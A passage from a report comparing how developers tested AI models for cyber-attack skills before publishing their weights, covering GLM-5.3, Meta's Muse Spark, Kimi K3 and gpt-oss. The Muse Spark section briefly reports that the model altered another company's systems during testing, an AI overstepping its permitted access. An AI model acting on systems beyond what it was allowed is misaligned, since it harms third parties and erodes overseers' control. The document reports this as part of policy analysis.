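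Z.ai also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the ordinary MIT licence. People had already been using it on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who had made it. By 2 September, users had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full model about 94,000 times, according to noze. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 includes no cyber scores for Flash. Flash may well be less dangerous than the full model, but its popularity is a good reason to test a family's smaller models as well as its flagship.

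### Meta and Muse Spark

Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model from 9 July 2026 but did not disclose until 5 August that the model had altered another company's systems during testing. Early customers had therefore chosen the model without knowing this. Irregular, the testing company that had made the configuration error, later tested GLM-5.3.

Meta still planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, when MacCarthy wrote about the incident eight days after its disclosure. The model's behavior online is relevant to that plan because anyone who downloads an open version could connect it to the internet, though the configuration error is not a reason to keep the weights private.

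Meta's framework rates each kind of release separately, which could explain why Meta keeps one version closed and opens another. But a company can also have commercial reasons for doing this, and MacCarthy treats publishing weights as a business decision. The plan for version 1.2 is therefore not evidence that the model passed a safety test. An updated risk report with worst-case results for the open version would be better evidence.

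### Testing and release compared

The table leaves out Kimi K2.5, for which Moonshot published no safety evaluation, and Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta still planned to publish in mid-August.

| Model | Known tests before the weights came out | Compared with | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, with some outside testing | High threshold and existing open models | Supported it |
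| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Leading closed models and GLM-5.2 | None visible |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai and selected partners | Its predecessor and leading open and closed models | Delayed it by about two weeks |

Only OpenAI had said in advance what level of skill would count as too dangerous, and only OpenAI published worst-case tests. The government institutes tested one of these models before its planned release but had no say in what happened next. Most of the independent evidence about GLM-5.3 came too late to influence the decision.

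The choice of baseline also mattered. If Z.ai had asked OpenAI's question about marginal risk, it would have found that GLM-5.3 added little at finding flaws, where it scored less than five points above Kimi K3 on CyberGym, but much more at building attacks, where it led by 22 points on ExploitBench. A developer that took the ExploitBench result as seriously as OpenAI took marginal risk in biology would have had a strong reason to keep the weights private for longer. GLM-5.3 is therefore the clearest case here of a developer measuring a large advance in what open models could do and publishing the weights anyway.

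None of the four developers is on record as permanently withholding a model's weights because of a test result. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most cyber-capable models to registered organisations, with no end date. But both companies sell these models as closed services, so the restrictions limit who can use them rather than cancel an open release.

Developers may withhold a model's weights because of test results more often than the public record suggests. A developer that tests a model privately, finds it too dangerous to open and then sells it as a closed service has no obligation to explain why, and may prefer not to because the explanation would draw attention to the model's hazardous skills. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that tests never stop a release, but stronger evidence that outsiders can't yet rely on tests to stop one, because no developer has shown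 publicly that a bad result would lead it to keep its weights private.
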